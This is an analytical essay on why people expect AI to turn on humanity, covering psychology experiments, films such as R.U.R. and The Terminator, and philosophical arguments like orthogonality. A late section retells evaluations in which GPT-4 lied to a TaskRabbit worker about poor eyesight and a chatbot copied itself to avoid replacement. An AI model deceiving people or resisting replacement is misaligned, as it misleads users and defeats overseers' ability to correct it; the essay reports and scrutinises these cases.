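In a follow-up study, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), Americans watched a film of robots carrying out various tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources, safety and human distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

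The researchers then looked at whether feeling threatened could account for these attitudes. Both kinds of threat helped explain them statistically, and the realistic threat was often the better explanation. So people who oppose autonomous robots may worry more about losing their work or getting hurt than about losing their special status as humans.

Together with the Corion experiments, this is fairly good evidence that independence makes machines seem more threatening. But "can disregard human commands" is almost a description of a danger, so viewers had little to infer. Corion's independence was harmless, since it only read about the weather, and this independence had a small effect on perceived harm. Independence may frighten people mainly when it includes the ability to refuse an order. That would fit the self-defence and domination motives, in which the AI resists human control, but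 it has no particular connection with the judgement motive.

### Between person, animal and tool

Laakasuo and colleagues argue more generally that people have trouble predicting machines because evolution has not prepared them for something that is both an artefact and an agent. People therefore apply the rules for one familiar category or another, and the mistakes they make depend on which they choose.

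People who think of AI as a tool tend to say that it only does what people have programmed it to do. Some respondents gave this as a reason not to worry about extinction. Laakasuo and colleagues reply that this is true but misleading, because programmers can instruct a system to learn without knowing what it will learn. In 2013, DeepMind's researchers gave a program only the changing pixels on the screen of several Atari games and had it maximise its score. The program learned how to play by itself, and its task was the same whether the game was about flying a plane or killing characters.

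People who think of AI as a person mistakenly assume that a conscious self, with feelings and wishes, is behind any intelligent behaviour directed at a goal. This is usually a good assumption about humans, but it leads them to think that a machine that kills must have wanted somebody dead. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that a machine could kill without any such desire, because killing is an efficient step towards its goal.

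People can also believe a machine is perfectly rational. In 2017, nobody volunteered to give up a seat on an overbooked United Airlines flight, so software chose a passenger to remove. The staff did not question the choice, and the man lost a tooth and suffered a concussion when he was dragged off. Laakasuo and colleagues think the staff may have treated the program as an unemotional, unbiased authority, though they admit that rigid companies produce similar results without AI. Someone who sees machines this way might also take an AI's condemnation of humanity more seriously than a human critic's, because the AI would seem impartial.

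The argument explains why the same person can talk about AI as a mere tool one day and as a scheming mind the next. It explains much less well why people expect AI to be hostile. Robots also remind people of pets and children, and Laakasuo and colleagues argue that people are often too ready to see complicated technology as good or at least harmless. Their article reviews earlier findings and does not test whether confusion about categories makes anyone expect AI to attack.

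### Are people projecting human rivalry onto machines?

Steven Pinker offers a more direct explanation for the hostile machine, which is that people give it an "alpha-male psychology", the motives of ambitious men. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of attaining a goal, while the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. He argues that the human urge to dominate comes from natural selection. Engineers do not build machines that way, so he sees no reason to expect a clever machine to want to depose its masters. He finds it telling that so few prophets of AI imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule the world.

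Another version of the argument is that people fear AI because they fear strangers. *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist's essay in Quillette, says that people from other groups were a constant danger before there were courts and laws. Natural selection therefore favoured people who became wary at any sign of an unknown mind, and warier still if the stranger seemed capable. For example, a sophisticated weapon lying in the grass would be more frightening than a fishing rod. The essay suggests that the same instinct now responds to powerful AI. It compares AI with aliens, which in stories often want to conquer and plunder as human invaders do, and with ghosts, which turn murderous for no clear reason.

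Both versions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Pinker offers no experiment, and hostile ghosts may be common simply because they make better stories than contented ones. The group-threat research shows that people can react to robots somewhat as they react to rival groups. But NAO did not seem more threatening when it outperformed people, as it should have if capable strangers were frightening in themselves. Unfamiliarity does not explain much either, since in 2023 Americans who often used AI were more worried about extinction than those who never used it.

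People also project traits other than rivalry onto AI. The British participants who read about OmegaAI expected greater intelligence to make it care more about avoiding harm, which is very different from the power-hungry male Pinker describes. A good test of Pinker's claim would be to check whether competitive people are more likely than others to expect competitive machines.

Even if Pinker is right about where the fear comes from, the fear could still be justified. A man might distrust his accountant only because she reminds him of his sister, but the accountant might still be stealing from him. Showing that AI is safe requires examining how AI systems behave and what they are trying to achieve.

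Specialists who worry about AI accept much of Pinker's starting point, but disagree with him about what follows. His claim that intelligence does not supply its own goals is close to the orthogonality thesis. A chess program takes control of the centre of the board because that helps it win, and it has no wish to humiliate anybody. If instrumental convergence holds, a machine might similarly seek money or influence because they help it achieve its goal, so building it without a male ego would not necessarily remove the danger.

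Some of Pinker's admirers think he has missed this reply. One reader who loves his books commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site. The reader was sad that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing that he knew about instrumental convergence, and also mentioned corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

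This is a little unfair to the 2015 essay, which does consider a machine that pursues one goal, such as obtaining energy, at the expense of human safety. Pinker answered that engineers would build in safeguards as they went along, and would have plenty of time because progress was slow. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, which weakens his reassurance about time but doesn't affect whether people project their own motives onto machines.

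Laakasuo and colleagues also discuss Pinker's view that people would not build a powerful AI with harmful aims and would switch it off if it misbehaved. They agree only to the extent that human institutions are willing and able to prevent conflict.

The dispute has continued into late 2026. In September, Pinker (2026) wrote *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* to the blogger, who had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but warns that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been dishonourable. In November, Pinker returned to intelligence, altruism and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Days later he was the guest on Shermer's podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), about whether greater intelligence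 brings a desire for power.

### Who is more likely to fear machines?

People's fear of robots may depend more on their beliefs about robots than on what the robots are like. Mays (2024), in *Authentic impediments*, found that the robots' traits had no significant effect on fear of them. The strongest predictors were beliefs about whether robots threaten human identity, whether they are moral and whether they have agency, along with ideas about robots from the media. This partly conflicts with the android experiment, in which appearance did matter, but only in combination with a claim about what robots could do.

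In Mays's study, people were also more afraid if they were prone to anxiety, felt less competent with technology, or believed that they controlled what happened in their own lives. A machine with a will of its own would take away some of that control.

In a doctoral dissertation, Andrea Grundke reports two online experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, in which people found robots that can read human minds eerie. They were less averse to robots that read only emotions, as people do with each other. These results hardly depended on participants' personality traits. The idea of being judged by a machine might be more uncomfortable if it knew what people prefer to hide, but the experiments measured eeriness, not fear of judgement.

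People with a low opinion of humankind may expect a clear-sighted machine to share it, but this link between misanthropy and the judgement motive is for now a guess. The experiments with Corion and the robot films don't settle the question, because they measured how harmful or threatening machines seem, not what opinion of humans people expect a machine to hold.

But someone could also be fond of humanity and still fear that a machine with stricter standards would condemn it. The meat-eating students in Minson and Monin's study similarly thought well of themselves but expected vegetarians to think badly of them. A survey with questions adapted from that study could test whether people who despise humanity are the most likely to expect a harsh verdict, as they should be if misanthropy is the source of the fear. If people instead fear a stricter judge, their own opinion of humanity should matter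 much less.

Evidence about how culture affects attitudes to robots is contradictory. Yogeeswaran and colleagues mention research in which Japanese participants disliked androids more than Americans or Australians did, despite Japan's reputation for liking robots. In another study, Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to robots in general than Americans did. A third study found few differences between Americans and Japanese. Yogeeswaran and colleagues recruited only Americans so that cultural differences would not complicate their results, and Pauketat and colleagues' participants were also American.

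Those cross-cultural comparisons are all at least ten years old and concern attitudes to robots. Whether someone finds an android charming or repulsive doesn't necessarily show whether they worry about a superintelligence or expect the android to rebel. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence of whether people in Japan or China are more or less likely than Americans to picture AI as a rival.

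## What have films and novels taught audiences to expect?

Films and novels are full of machines that attack people. In the best-known stories, the machines tend to be defending themselves, taking revenge or following an instruction too far, and they seldom attack because they have condemned humanity. It is unclear how much of the public's fear comes from fiction. A survey experiment with 1,000 Americans found no effect on people in general, but a possible one on keen science fiction fans.

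### Why fictional machines turn on people

The word "robot" comes from Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 Czech play in which robots exterminate humanity. A factory makes artificial workers, who do the world's work and fight its wars. People stop having children, and then the robots revolt. In their manifesto, the robots claim to be stronger and more intelligent than humans, call man a parasite ("the blight of the universe" in another translation), and order all robots to kill all humans and go back to work.

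This is the judgement motive, but the robots' complaint is that humans are idle. The passages the characters read aloud don't mention cruelty or damage to nature. The robots spare one man, a builder called Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do.

The characters also offer other explanations. Radius, the robots' leader, wants to be master over people. When Alquist asks him after the massacre why the robots did it, Radius answers that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and tells him to read history. Radius could read everything because Helena, the factory manager's wife, had placed him in the library.

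Dr Gall, a scientist at the factory, blames himself for making some of the robots more irritable. Helena had asked him to change them, hoping robots would hate people less if they were more human. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in a million. Busman blames the sheer number of robots and the customers who kept ordering them.

Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* treats Radius's victory speech as the origin of the evil robot. Writers after Capek gave their machines a wide range of motives.

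| Work | Why the machine turns | Closest motive |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | The robots despise humans as idle and inferior, and want to rule | Judgement and domination |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | A war computer called AM hates humans for giving it a mind but no freedom to use it | Domination (revenge) |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | The ship's computer, HAL 9000, learns that the astronauts may disconnect it, which it believes would endanger the mission | Self-defence |
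| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A defence computer built to prevent war decides that it must govern people to do so | Side effect, with some judgement |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | The defence network Skynet decides that all humans are a threat to it | Self-defence |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | After a war in which humans blocked out the sun, the machines farm them for energy | Side effect, with some judgement |
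| *I, Robot* (2004) | The central computer, VIKI, concludes that wars and pollution show people cannot look after themselves | Judgement, but in order to protect humanity |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Ultron, a peacekeeping program, decides that humanity itself is the obstacle to peace | Judgement |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | An AI called the Entity takes over nuclear arsenals to wipe out humanity, and the film says little about why | Unclear, perhaps domination |
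| *Tron: Ares* (2025) | A security program kills people who obstruct its orders to get hold of a rival company's secret | Misuse and side effect |

In these ten works, only Capek's robots and Ultron clearly condemn humanity and also set out to remove it. Ultron is closer to the everyday story because he condemns people for their violence, though he also has a personal grudge against his maker, Tony Stark.

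VIKI accuses people of waging war and poisoning the planet, much as the AI in the everyday story does, but it concludes that they need a guardian. It is willing to kill some of them to keep the rest safe. Colossus also thinks humans are their own worst enemy, and it offers them peace if they obey.

In *The Matrix*, a program called Agent Smith tells a captured rebel that humans are a disease and compares them to a virus. But motives other than moral condemnation drive the plot. The machines Smith works for keep people alive because they need the energy, and Smith himself mostly wants to leave the simulated city because he can't stand the smell.

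Skynet attacks humanity to protect itself, not because of any moral complaint. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future explains that it saw everyone as a threat, and the 1991 sequel adds that its operators had tried to shut it down. HAL kills for a similar reason, after reading the astronauts' lips as they discuss disconnecting it. Because HAL insists that it is protecting the mission, it is a better example than most fictional machines of Russell's argument that a machine will protect itself in order to complete its task.

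The military computer in *WarGames* (1983) nearly destroys the world without any hostility. A teenager starts what he thinks is a computer game, and the computer prepares to launch real missiles. According to a guide to AI films from the broadcaster KQED, nobody told the defence network that they were just "playing".

### Why writers like a machine that explains itself

The side-effect account would be hard to make into a thriller. Suppose an AI covers the world's farmland with machinery and people starve. It has no interest in them and nothing to say to them, so the hero can't argue with it and the audience has nobody to hate. A machine with a grievance is easier to dramatize because it can tell the hero its motive in under a minute.

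A machine that accuses humanity of war and pollution is especially useful to a scriptwriter because viewers know that much of the accusation is true. The hero has to answer it, usually with a brave or kind act that shows what the machine has missed. In *Age of Ultron*, a second AI, the Vision, sees the same flaws in humanity and decides to defend it.

An AI can create drama without passing moral judgement on humanity, as HAL shows. HAL is frightening partly because it stays polite while it kills, and it explains itself in a sentence or two. Skynet doesn't speak in the first *Terminator* film, so a human character explains its reasons. Judgement, revenge and fear all suit film because a character can state them in a line of dialogue.

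Stories about machines also need something to go wrong. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani had a language model list 824 films, series, novels and science books in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. They then asked people what they would want a machine to do in such situations. The fictional machines' choices matched people's wishes only 21.2% of the time.

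That figure doesn't describe science fiction as a whole, because people labelled the answers to only 51 questions and the model was searching for moral dilemmas. Sermanet and colleagues remark that science fiction often revolves around conflict.

Sermanet and colleagues relied on the model's memory of each story instead of giving it the scripts, and it got *The Terminator* wrong. It described a Skynet that launches its missiles out of logic, to "preserve life on this planet". The researchers point out that in the film, Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a danger to itself. The model had replaced self-defence with something very like the judgement motive.

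In *I, Robot*, the AI VIKI wants to preserve humanity under guard, and the computer in the 2008 thriller *Eagle Eye* tries to kill the leaders of the American government. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an academic article about how people see AI, mistakenly describes both machines as aiming to drive humans to extinction.

Two errors, one of them made by a machine, are weak evidence, but both make the plots sound more like the everyday story. Perhaps people combine Skynet's war with VIKI's speech and remember them as one film. A survey could easily test this by asking people who have seen *The Terminator* why Skynet attacked.

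### The hopes and fears in stories about AI

Hostile machines are only one part of what people imagine about AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped their themes into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for lives free of work, for example, and fear becoming redundant.

The fear of an uprising is paired with the hope for dominance, meaning power over other people. Someone builds an intelligent machine to defeat an enemy, and the machine turns on its owners. AM, Colossus and Skynet in the table fit this pattern, since all three begin as military computers. In these stories people bring the disaster on themselves by wanting a weapon, which is the author's judgement on humanity rather than the machine's.

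For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then surveyed 1,078 people online about all eight ideas, weighting the sample to represent the UK population. The survey took place before ChatGPT existed. Those who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation. They also rated each idea on two ten-point scales, one from concerned to excited and the other from unlikely to likely. The table counts only people who chose one to three or eight to ten.

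| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make everyday life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Strengthen the military (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
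| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Allow people to live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Make people more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The survey represented the uprising with the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". This was the third most familiar idea, and nearly twice as many people thought it likely as thought it unlikely. But someone could agree with the statement and expect computers only to beat people at tasks such as chess. More people were concerned about being replaced by machines, or about preferring a machine's company, than about the power of computers.

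When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), two named *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, one *Star Wars*, and one *I, Robot*. Spielberg's film, which is about a robot boy who wants his human mother to love him, may have come to mind mostly because of its title.

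Cave and colleagues found that 39% of people in lower social grades had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47% of people in higher grades. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people in lower grades to know the idea well because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless news about AI with the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*. Men were more likely to know it than women (48% against 39%), perhaps because publishers and studios aimed science fiction at boys for most of its history.

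### Friendly machines, in Japan and elsewhere

People imagined helpful machines long before hostile ones became a film genre. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens with understanding and strength who help him in his forge. Modern equivalents include the droids of *Star Wars* and the android officer Data in *Star Trek*.

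At the start of *WALL-E* (2008), people have buried the Earth in rubbish and left, which is the same evidence used against humanity in the everyday story about AI turning against people. But the small waste-disposal robot left behind is lonely and doesn't condemn anyone. He finds a living seedling, and his discovery eventually brings people home to repair the planet. The villain, a ship's autopilot, tries to stop their return because it is obeying an old order to stay away.

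In *Her* (2013), an operating system becomes far more intelligent than the man who loves her. She outgrows humans and leaves, without concluding that they are harmful. Her departure breaks his heart but hurts nobody else.

Japan's best-known fictional robots are friends and protectors. Astro Boy, a comic-book hero since the 1950s, defends people, and Doraemon is a robot cat who comes from the future to help a hapless schoolboy. Cave and colleagues mention evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about having an AI as a friend. Stories like these may have encouraged that attitude, but people who already liked robots would also buy more comics about friendly ones.

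The contrast between countries is not clean, either, since the older studies of attitudes to robots conflict.

Chinese audiences can see a machine judge human behaviour harshly in domestic films as well as Hollywood ones. In the blockbuster *The Wandering Earth* (2019), a space station's computer, MOSS, gives up on rescuing the Earth in order to save a store of embryos and seeds. When an astronaut destroys it to attempt the rescue anyway, MOSS remarks that expecting humans to stay rational is a luxury.

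### Do films cause the expectation?

It's hard to compare people who have seen films about AI with people who haven't, because so few haven't. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure doesn't separate films from social media.

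To show that fiction changes what people expect, researchers need to control who is exposed to it, or at least who is thinking about it. In a study of autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision, political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter controlled who was thinking about fiction. They describe the study on the politics site Good Authority.

Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. People did not object more when a question called the weapons "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do. Half of the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons. This made no significant difference to the opinions of the sample as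 a whole either.

In one survey, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, so the films may have made them wary, or wary people may enjoy films about dangerous machines. The same uncertainty applies to other surveys that link science fiction viewing to attitudes to technology, and to Mays's finding that ideas about robots from the media help to predict fear of them.

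The heavy viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. This is better evidence, because the researchers decided the order of the questions. It suggests that reminding fans about science fiction affects their opinions, though not that films led them to support a ban in the first place. The effect also appeared only among the most avid viewers, a small group, so it is more likely to be a fluke than an effect that appeared in everybody.

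Few respondents in Young and Carpenter's study mentioned science fiction when they explained their opinions of autonomous weapons. They gave moral and tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill, and Young and Carpenter conclude that the public mostly fears the weapons themselves. The study is weaker evidence about fear of a rebellious AI, since a person can object to an autonomous weapon that does exactly what its owner wants.

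Fiction might also influence policy through a few well-placed people, even if it doesn't sway the public. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, studied this possibility by interviewing leading campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and attending their main events. Such interviews can show how campaigners use stories, but not how the stories affect audiences.

A newer experiment found that one reading session can change people's views of AI, although the texts were not fiction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, since the data were about 147,000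 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. The ratio for the second change was about 37.

The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the plot of *The Terminator*. Hou and colleagues compared the readers only with their own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about testing and control the second time, which may explain some of the change in the readers' answers about testing.

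Another 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI systems. Half of the texts used human-like language, such as saying that models "think" and "make decisions", and half avoided it. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. Together with the "killer robots" result, this suggests that vivid wording has little effect unless the content is also alarming.

None of these researchers showed people a film and then asked what a superintelligence would do. They could randomly assign people to watch VIKI's speech, the soldier's account of Skynet or a scene from *WALL-E*, and ask them some weeks later why an AI might attack. If people learn an AI's possible motives from fiction, those who saw VIKI should mention war and pollution more often than the others.

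The timing also counts against films as the main cause of public concern. Concern in YouGov's British polls jumped only around the time ChatGPT arrived, when *The Terminator* was nearly 40 years old. Old films may still have given people an idea of where the news might lead.

The films' influence is easy to overestimate because people mention them so often. Someone who writes "Skynet" under a video of a leaping robot may only mean that the robot is scary, and might have thought so without the films. Similarly, someone who calls an official "Big Brother" need not have learned to dislike surveillance from George Orwell.

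Popular Science makes this leap from mention to cause when it claims that Stephen Hawking wrote about robots annihilating humanity because of the film *Transcendence* (2014). It also says that science fiction "can trick even geniuses into embarrassing themselves". Hawking and his co-authors did publish their warning when the film came out, but newspapers like articles with a topical hook, so the release date isn't evidence of where he got the idea.

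### Fiction as a record of older fears

The rival explanation is that writers draw on fears their audiences already have. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* applies monster theory, a school of literary criticism in which monsters express what a culture dreads and secretly wants. On this view, people fear AI because it may take their jobs and are attracted to it because of what it could do for them, and AI characters in stories embody both feelings.

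*R.U.R.* supports this reading. No electronic computer existed in 1920, so Capek can't have been responding to one. The play draws heavily on the labour disputes of its time. One of the managers exclaims of the robots' manifesto, "who taught them these phrases?" It addresses "Robots throughout the world", much as communists addressed the workers of the world, and calls man a parasite, as revolutionaries called factory owners.

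The complaints of fictional machines have also changed with public worries. During the Cold War, writers imagined defence computers with missiles. By the time of *The Matrix* and *I, Robot*, the machines were talking about the state of the planet. How closely these stories followed the news suggests that films were not the original source of the fears. Ten famous works are a small, hand-picked sample, though, and a determined search would find exceptions.

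The two explanations can both be true. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* lists films about robots that rise against their makers, from *The Mechanical Man* to *The Matrix*, and says that they "play on, and exacerbate, such fears". A writer may start with a vague unease that audiences already feel about machines, then add a plot and a motive for the machines to rebel. Audiences might then get the motive from the film, even though they were uneasy before it. This would be consistent with the experiments, which measured how much people worried but not which motive they expected.

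Stories may also influence AI systems, which learn from text that includes a lot of science fiction, but this is separate from how stories affect people.

### True stories told as horror stories

Some of the most frightening stories about AI describe real tests. Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* traces two of these stories back to the transcripts.

In 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari drew gasps from the audience of the American television program *The Daily Show* with a story about OpenAI's model GPT-4. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could solve captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. In Harari's version, GPT-4 could not, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

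The transcripts show that the researchers instructed GPT-4 to hire a human, told it that it already had a TaskRabbit account, and gave it a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They dealt with the worker on its behalf. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas but the worker could. Harari's version closely follows OpenAI's own published account, which left out the prompts and the human help.

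Retellings that omit those details make it seem as if GPT-4 came up with the whole scheme. The details suggest that people guided the scheme and GPT-4 improvised one good line. The essay suggests that companies may like such stories because they make the product sound powerful, which is plausible, but it offers no evidence of anyone's intentions. Even careful retellings can contain errors, and Quanta Magazine had to correct its description of how humans had guided the model.

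In London in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told a story about a chatbot that learned researchers were going to replace it and copied itself onto another server. He concluded that it really did not want to be shut down.

The essay compares this with transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Its researchers had told the chatbot that nothing mattered except promoting renewable energy. They then let it find an email saying that the company no longer shared that goal and was therefore replacing the chatbot. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself. Hinton told Quanta Magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a report by Anthropic, so he may have had a different test in mind.

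In the first story the machine lies to finish a job, and in the second it protects a goal that people gave it. Neither story is about a machine that thinks badly of humanity. But people who hear only that an AI deceived a man, or refused to die, can easily fill in the rest of the plot from films.

The tests still have some value despite the missing prompts. Nobody told GPT-4 to say that it had poor eyesight, and the worker believed it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, rejects Hinton's view that any sufficiently intelligent agent will want to survive. But she warns in the essay that systems with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

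The essay concludes that people have no reason to fear an AI tricking or destroying them to avoid shutdown, unless somebody tells it to. That goes well beyond what two corrected anecdotes can support. Later in 2026, news reports covered real agents that had ignored their instructions, and those reports were alarming without leaving anything out.

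## Is the common reasoning right?

The everyday argument for an AI that condemns humanity is weak, although an AI could still destroy humanity for other reasons. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A superintelligence would grasp moral truth.
2. Humans do great harm.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral truth acts on it.
4. Removing humanity would be morally better than reforming it.
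5. The machine would be able to remove humanity.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 17%.

### Would a superintelligence know right from wrong?

The best support for thinking that a smarter AI would understand morality better is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If cruelty is wrong as objectively as seven is prime, a mind much better than ours at discovering facts should also be better at discovering moral ones.

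Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, repeats computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Most of the outstanding ones left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, perhaps because their intelligence helped them see through Nazi ideology. But many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish, so they had every reason to leave and to oppose Hitler whether or not they were unusually good at moral reasoning.

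A machine could learn a lot about morality even if there were no moral facts. There would still be facts about what people consider wrong, and about what they would consider wrong if they were better informed and more consistent. A superintelligence could learn both from what people write and do. In this weaker form, the premise is very plausible. Americans have already rated GPT-4's explanations of moral judgements above those of university students.

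Knowing the facts about human behaviour is not enough to make an AI condemn it. The philosopher David Hume complained in the 18th century that writers on morality slip from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how. "Humans have driven many species to extinction" is a statement about what is the case. To conclude from it that humans ought to be eliminated, you have to add a value, such as that other species matter more than people.

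A moral realist can answer that the missing value is another fact for the machine to discover, but the machine would still need a reason to care about it.

### Does knowing what is right lead to doing it?

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent AI must be motivated to act morally. Moral internalists believe that a moral judgement always motivates the person who makes it, at least a little. Followers of Immanuel Kant believe that moral requirements apply to every rational being, so a perfectly rational machine that acted wrongly would be making a mistake in its reasoning. Dung also discusses an argument by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who point out that even humans can step back from their goals and ask whether they are reasonable and morally defensible. A superintelligence should be able to do the same, and might then settle on better goals.

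These views, combined with moral realism, make the best case that a superintelligence would act on moral truth. But internalism alone is too weak to support the everyday argument, because other motives can outweigh a moral one. For example, many people think factory farming is wrong and feel slightly bad about it, but still buy factory-farmed chicken.

The main objection is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. Hume similarly thought that people could use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want.

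Stuart Armstrong, another defender of the thesis, asks what its opponents would have to believe. If no superintelligence could have the final goal of making paperclips, then engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence that cured diseases would always fail to build one that made paperclips, however much time and money they had. A less intelligent machine that already had this goal would also be unable to build a smarter successor that shared it. It is hard to see what would stop the engineers or the machine.

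Dung's defence includes more concessions to the other side. A superintelligence might know which goals are morally right and be able to change its own. But it would usually have no reason to, because it would judge the change by the goals it already had. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. Changing that goal might lead him to join the opposing team, so by his current goal, the change would be a bad idea. Similarly, an AI that cared only about a company's share price would know that starting to care about honesty might cost the company money.

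This is convincing for an agent with a single fixed goal, but less so for a mind with many vague and conflicting goals, which could use some of them to criticise the others, as people do. Dung also makes clear that most of the argument is meant to rebut objections to the orthogonality thesis, not to prove it.

The thesis doesn't imply that AI systems will have bad goals, either. Developers can train them to behave well, and teaching them moral reasons seems to help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its model Claude on examples of an AI passing up chances to do wrong. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. In these models, learning moral reasons and behaving well went together because the company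 trained them that way, so the results don't show that a machine would become good just by becoming more intelligent.

### Would a moral machine want people gone?

Suppose the machine knows what is right and always does it. Dung points out that if killing everyone were the morally best thing to do, people arguably should not resist. Someone who accepts the everyday argument and still wants humanity to survive is hoping that the machine will do the wrong thing.

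Humans do great harm to each other and to animals, but a fair judge would also count the good they do and would look at individuals. A newborn has played no part in driving species extinct, and a subsistence farmer has contributed very little to climate change. Most moral traditions forbid killing the innocent to stop the guilty, and an AI that took morality seriously would need a very strong reason to do it.

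It is hard to find a moral reason for an AI to wipe out humanity if it could reform us instead. A machine able to kill eight billion people against their will would presumably also be extremely good at science and persuasion. It could invent cheaper clean energy or meat grown without animals, and talk governments into adopting them. So the more capable the machine is, the less it needs to kill anyone. Destruction is often easier than reform, so a machine might become able to wipe people out before it could reform them. But if it was moral and still getting smarter, it could wait until it was capable of reform.

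Removing humans would not end suffering, either. Wild animals would still starve and eat each other, and no people would be left who might learn to help them.

Moral philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would be bad. Torres (2025) sets out three positions in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so a violent end is terrible but a peaceful, voluntary one might be acceptable. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything humanity could have become. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. But even a pro-extinctionist can be horrified by mass killing, so a machine that had mastered moral philosophy would find little support in it for killing everyone.

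If intelligence makes a machine moral, it seems to follow that people would be safe with it. Melanie Mitchell reasons this way in a newspaper interview that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues quote in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). She does not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values, like killing all humans is not right". The British participants who expected a smarter OmegaAI to care more about avoiding harm reasoned similarly.

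### Metzinger's benevolent machine

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has given the most careful account of a moral machine that concludes humanity should end. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), he imagines a superintelligence that reasons about ethics better than any person and that people accept as an authority. It is kind, and it respects human interests and the values people originally gave it. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, so people should not have children.

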